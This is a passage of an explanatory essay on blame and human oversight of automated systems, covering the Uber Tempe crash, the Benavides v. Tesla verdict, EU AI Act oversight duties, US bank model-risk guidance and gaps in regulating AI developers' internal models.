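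Her lawyers disputed some of the evidence, saying she was reading work messages on an Uber phone and only listening to the programme, which was playing on her own phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Because of her plea, no jury had to decide between these accounts, but in both she was not looking at the road.

The defence's better argument was about what Uber had asked her to do. One of her lawyers told the judge that once Uber had left her alone in the car, it was only a matter of time before something like this happened. In an earlier motion, described in Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, the lawyers said Uber had told its drivers that the Volvo's automatic braking was always on. If so, Vasquez believed she had a protection that Uber had removed. The lawyers also said in the motion that a detective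 had told the grand jury he had never really considered how automation affects a driver.

### Experiments on automation complacency

Psychologists have tested how far attention fades when a system rarely fails. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to do two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught about 33% of its misses when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low, probably because the bad periods reminded them to check.

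When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught nearly all of the misses, so the complacency in this experiment came from competition between tasks. This partly counts against Vasquez, because the phone was a distraction that Uber had forbidden. But operators also had to use the tablet, and the laboratory participants watched for much less time than someone who drives the same loop night after night. Vasquez's car had prompted her to take over only once during her 39 minutes on public roads that evening.

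In a later experiment with real cars, Victor and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers told them about the car's limits and reminded them to watch the road. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Many of them had apparently expected the car to deal with it.

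An attentive Vasquez would therefore probably have saved Herzberg, but this is less certain than it appears from the NTSB's calculation of stopping distances. The 28% figure does not apply directly to Tempe, where the operators had far more training and the obstacle was a person.

The experiments also affect how much blame Uber deserves, because a company that employs 254 operators in one city can predict that some of them will stop paying attention, though not who or when. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, argued that Uber had become complacent too, because it removed the second operator when testing seemed to be going well.

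The human-factors website Visual Expert argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by stressing how badly people supervise automation and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The two findings are compatible if "cause" means only that the crash would probably not have happened had she been watching. The NTSB does not try to decide who was most to blame, but readers can easily take "probable cause" that way.

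### Moral crumple zones and responsibility gaps

Vasquez may have been what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls and the automation had made those mistakes more likely.

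Elish's idea applies to people who are blamed despite having had little control. A critic could argue that it doesn't fit Vasquez, because she could have stopped the car if she had been watching. Excusing everyone who supervises an automated system would also remove one reason to do the job properly. Uber faced some consequences too. Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the company sold its self-driving division in December 2020.

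This reply justifies holding Vasquez responsible, but not holding only her responsible in criminal court. Her guilt did not make Uber's decisions any safer, and several parties can be fully to blame for the same death. Elish's term describes the overall legal result well, even if the conviction was fair.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had raised the opposite worry, that nobody would be responsible, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know enough about it and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, but the machine cannot be held responsible either.

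One answer is that people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict the exact failure. Nobody at Uber could have known that the software would classify Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn, but the company knew that its software made mistakes, and its engineers had written the rules that discarded an object's earlier positions and delayed braking. In 2018, Sven Nyholm made the related argument that self-driving cars are like subordinates whose work people direct and supervise, so responsibility remains with the people who can stop or change them.

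These answers work less well if hundreds of people each contribute a little to a system's behaviour and none of them can see the whole risk. The Tempe crash is not a good example of Matthias's gap, because the NTSB traced most of what went wrong to particular decisions. People could have answered for those decisions, but the criminal case did not require them to.

### Dividing fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

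A Florida jury divided the fault for another crash between the driver and Tesla. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control a car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

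In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Under Florida law, each party generally pays only its own percentage, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's share from Tesla.

| | Total loss | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
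|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59.0 million | $19.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million | $46.9 million |
| Total | $129.0 million | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, not to compensate for a loss. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. A company with a third of the fault may therefore have to pay much more than a third of the victims' losses.

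Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He was speeding, he had taken his eyes off the road, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla said that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. According to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. The jury seems to have accepted much of Tesla's argument, since it assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but it did not agree that his neglect excused the company.

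The percentages are a judgement, and another jury might have chosen different ones, but they allowed the court to treat the driver as mainly at fault and the design as partly at fault. That was not possible in the criminal case against Vasquez, where the only question was whether she was guilty, and prosecutors had to be ready to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. Civil plaintiffs need to show only that their claim is more likely true than not.

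Splitting fault this way would have mattered less to Herzberg's family, because an employer usually has to pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work. Uber would probably have owed the family both its own share and Vasquez's. McGee was Tesla's customer, not its employee, so the division of fault determined how much the company had to pay.

Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict within weeks, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The coalition objects to a legal duty to include safety features that are not standard in the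 industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending. If the court accepts that argument, it will be harder to hold a manufacturer responsible for a design that breaks no specific rule.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict. If it does not, they ask it to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the limit were based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, it would be about $128 million, and the company's total would fall to about $170 million. If it were based on the victims' full losses, it would be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

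## Who must supervise under the law: the EU AI Act and US bank rules

Uber could leave one employee alone in a test car partly because no binding rule specified how it had to supervise its operators. A jury can divide fault after a crash, as one did in the Tesla case, but it can't assign supervisory duties in advance. The European Union's AI Act assigns them for systems it classes as high-risk. American regulators have given banks detailed guidance on supervising their models since 2011.

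### Provider and deployer duties in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. One high-risk group is safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices. Another group is systems for listed uses, which include hiring, education and judging whether a person is creditworthy. The list covers a bank's scores for loan applicants but not a website's house price estimates.

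Most of the duties fall on the system's provider, and fewer on the deployer that uses it.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Logs | Build in automatic logging; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
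| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
| Accuracy | Reach a suitable level and state it in the instructions | Ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, data and changes | No equivalent duty |
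| Monitoring after sale | Collect and analyse performance data under a written plan | Watch the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report to the national authority | Tell the provider at once, then the authority |

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each output, so someone who watches and can intervene may be enough. It also doesn't limit how many cases one person may oversee.

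Article 26 requires the deployer to ensure that overseers have competence and authority, which resemble what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power. A bank would break this rule if it assigned oversight to an untrained clerk, or to a clerk whose manager forbids overrides, even if the provider had designed the controls perfectly.

The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A credit model's slow loss of accuracy would not automatically count, so detecting it depends on routine monitoring. It could count if it made the bank discriminate unlawfully against women. Breaking the main provider or deployer duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide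 turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

### The new dates

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, the start date for listed uses such as credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

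A system sold to a private company before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. This gives sellers a reason to launch early and buyers a reason to avoid updating old systems, even when an update would improve them.

The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so the overseer of a credit model will still need to be competent from December 2027. However, the amendments weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that people using AI for them knew enough about it. Now they must support those people in learning about it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

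### A bank that retrains a bought model

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model in 2028. The provider must first assess whether the model complies with the Act. For credit scoring, it does this without an outside inspector. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the model in an EU database.

Before using the model, the bank must assess how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights. It must then assign overseers, monitor the scores, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them. It can meet some of these duties, including monitoring, by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

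Two years later, the bank retrains the model on data from 50,000 of its own customers. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider if the retraining is a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the model's purpose.

| What the bank does | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|
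| Retrains within limits that the provider planned and assessed | Original provider |
| Retrains outside those limits without affecting compliance or purpose | Original provider |
| Retrains outside those limits in a way that affects compliance | Bank |
| Uses the score to screen job applicants | Bank |
| Sells the model under its own name | Bank, though a contract may divide the duties differently |

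The bank can't tell whether unplanned retraining affects compliance without testing the new model. It has reason to worry because its data shows how accepted customers repaid their loans but not how rejected applicants would have. If the old model rejected most people under 25, the new one will learn about young borrowers from the few the old model accepted. The Act requires training data to represent the people the system will be used on, so a cautious bank would prepare to take on the provider's duties.

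If the bank becomes the provider, it must carry out a new conformity assessment before using the retrained model. It must also have its own technical documentation, risk management and monitoring plan, and report serious incidents itself. The bank keeps its duties as deployer, so the same organisation builds the model, assesses it and oversees its use.

The seller is no longer the provider of that version, but it must help the bank comply. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A seller is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, but that exemption is a poor fit for a product sold for credit scoring. The duty would help with the problem hospitals faced with Epic's sepsis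 alert, where the seller knew the design and the hospital had the outcomes. However, the seller can disclose only the failures it knows about, and retraining may create others.

### Independent challenge in American banks

An American bank would be responsible for validating the credit model before and after retraining it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, applied equally to models that banks built and models they bought. The Fed wrote it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017.

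The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), its version of the 2011 text, says challengers have better incentives if they work separately from the developers and the bank rewards them for good criticism. It also calls for technical skill, and for enough authority, or support from senior managers, that others act on the challengers' findings. The testers who doubted OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 had technical skill but not enough influence.

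The FDIC text also warns against relying on a model's users to challenge it, since they are less likely to question results that benefit them. A loan department with a sales target, for example, has little reason to complain that the model approves too many people.

Validation under the 2011 guidance had three parts. First, reviewers examined whether the model's design and data made sense. Second, while the model was in use, they checked that its inputs were still accurate and that nobody had changed its code without approval, and they compared it with alternatives. Third, they compared its predictions with what happened.

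After an adjustment, the bank was supposed to test the old and new versions against the same outcomes. In the retraining example, it would keep scoring applicants with the bought model alongside the retrained one. If the retrained version did no better, the developers would probably need to change it again before it replaced the original. Defaults can take years to appear, so the bank would also need earlier signs, such as missed first payments.

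Banks were to review every model at least once a year and keep a register of models in use, under development or recently retired. If the register also records each model's data sources, the bank can look up every model that uses faulty data, such as wrong income figures from a supplier.

### The 2026 replacement

In April 2026 the three regulators replaced this guidance. The covering letter is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the new principles are in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

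| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered by the Fed | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | Challengers need enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
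| Register | Banks should keep one | Described as common practice |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new text keeps effective challenge, outcome checks and the validation of bought models. A bank that customises a bought model should document, justify and evaluate its changes. A bank may start using a model before validation if the business need is urgent, provided it considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

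The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model can therefore no longer tell the bank's managers that departing from the guidance is itself a fault.

The exclusion of generative AI and agents also drew criticism. American Banker complained in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that bankers would have to work out many of the risks themselves. The Fed's text leaves banks to decide which controls suit these systems, and the regulators said they would soon ask for comments on the subject.

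In November the OCC went further with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, so it includes ordinary software. The framework suggests that controls could become stronger as the possible consequences grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

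Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework describes what an examiner may ask about, which could still affect what banks do.

### An overseer and an independent tester

The EU rules require a competent person to oversee the system in use, and the American guidance emphasises independent testing, so they catch different faults. Suppose the retrained model predicts that 5% of borrowers with irregular incomes will default, but the true rate is 8%. A loan officer who approves 40 such loans should see about two defaults if the model is right and about three if it is wrong. Three or more defaults would occur about a third of the time even if the model were right, so the officer can't tell from these loans that it is wrong.

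A validator with the results of 4,000 such loans would expect 200 defaults and find about 320. Chance normally moves that count by only about 14, so the error is obvious. But the validator has to wait for the defaults and would probably never notice that one applicant's income was missing a zero. The loan officer could spot the missing zero from a payslip and correct it before the bank refused the loan.

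The 2011 guidance recommended that banks track overrides, because a model probably needs revision if people consistently improve on it. A bank can check whether applicants repaid when an officer approved them and the model would have refused them. It can't check whether applicants the officer refused would have repaid, so an officer who is too strict may look more accurate than they are.

Neither the EU AI Act nor the US bank guidance fully covers both independent testing of models and human oversight of individual decisions. The EU requires providers to test credit models, but the people who built a model may also assess it. The US guidance recommends independent testers but doesn't require a person to oversee individual loan decisions. American hospitals that buy prediction software face lower expectations than banks do under this guidance, and many don't test the software on their own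 patients.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight duties

Ben Green argues that a duty to appoint an overseer can make a bad system look acceptable. His review of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), found that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies then create a false sense of security, give governments cover to adopt flawed algorithms, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. This is close to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones.

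Green instead proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. Article 14 answers part of the objection by requiring a design that people can oversee effectively, but it doesn't expressly require an experiment to show that ordinary staff catch the system's mistakes.

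One experiment on hiring and lending supports Green. In 2024, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research service reported on 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. A tester could have found the discrimination by comparing approval rates across many applicants.

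A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. These averages give little weight to rare, severe mistakes, and catching those may be the main reason for having an overseer.

The best evidence against rejecting human oversight altogether comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show wrong risk scores for some children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff had information from the call and county records, so they could form their own view. A loan officer who sees an applicant's documents may be able to do the same,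 but one who sees only the score probably can't.

Johann Laux, who co-wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased but would keep them. In 2023, Laux argued for institutions that also distrust the overseers and check their decisions. This would cost more than naming one responsible person, but it would reduce the risk that Green describes, because a record of missed errors would count against the system as well as the employee.

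### Models that stay inside a developer

The American bank guidance covers models that a bank builds for itself, and the 2011 register included models still under development. But the guidance applies only to banks, and an AI company that trains a model for its own researchers has no equivalent supervisor.

The EU AI Act also covers some internal use. For example, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model and uses it on applicants is both provider and deployer. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. An agent that writes code or runs experiments inside an AI company is also not on the high-risk list. So Article 14 would not have required anyone to supervise OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

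Separate EU rules require risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models. They apply to companies that place such models on the EU market and may cover a model's development before its release. They are harder to apply to a model that stays inside the company, like the research model behind most of the activity in OpenAI's incident. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, goes further by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

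Congress has three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which could be too late to prevent harm during testing.

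The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These evaluators would have less reason than company employees to protect a release date, and unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, they would not depend on the company's permission. But the missed warnings at OpenAI suggest that they would also need the power to stop a run, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

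Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, these measures would not start until July 2028, seven months after the EU's postponed rules for credit scoring.
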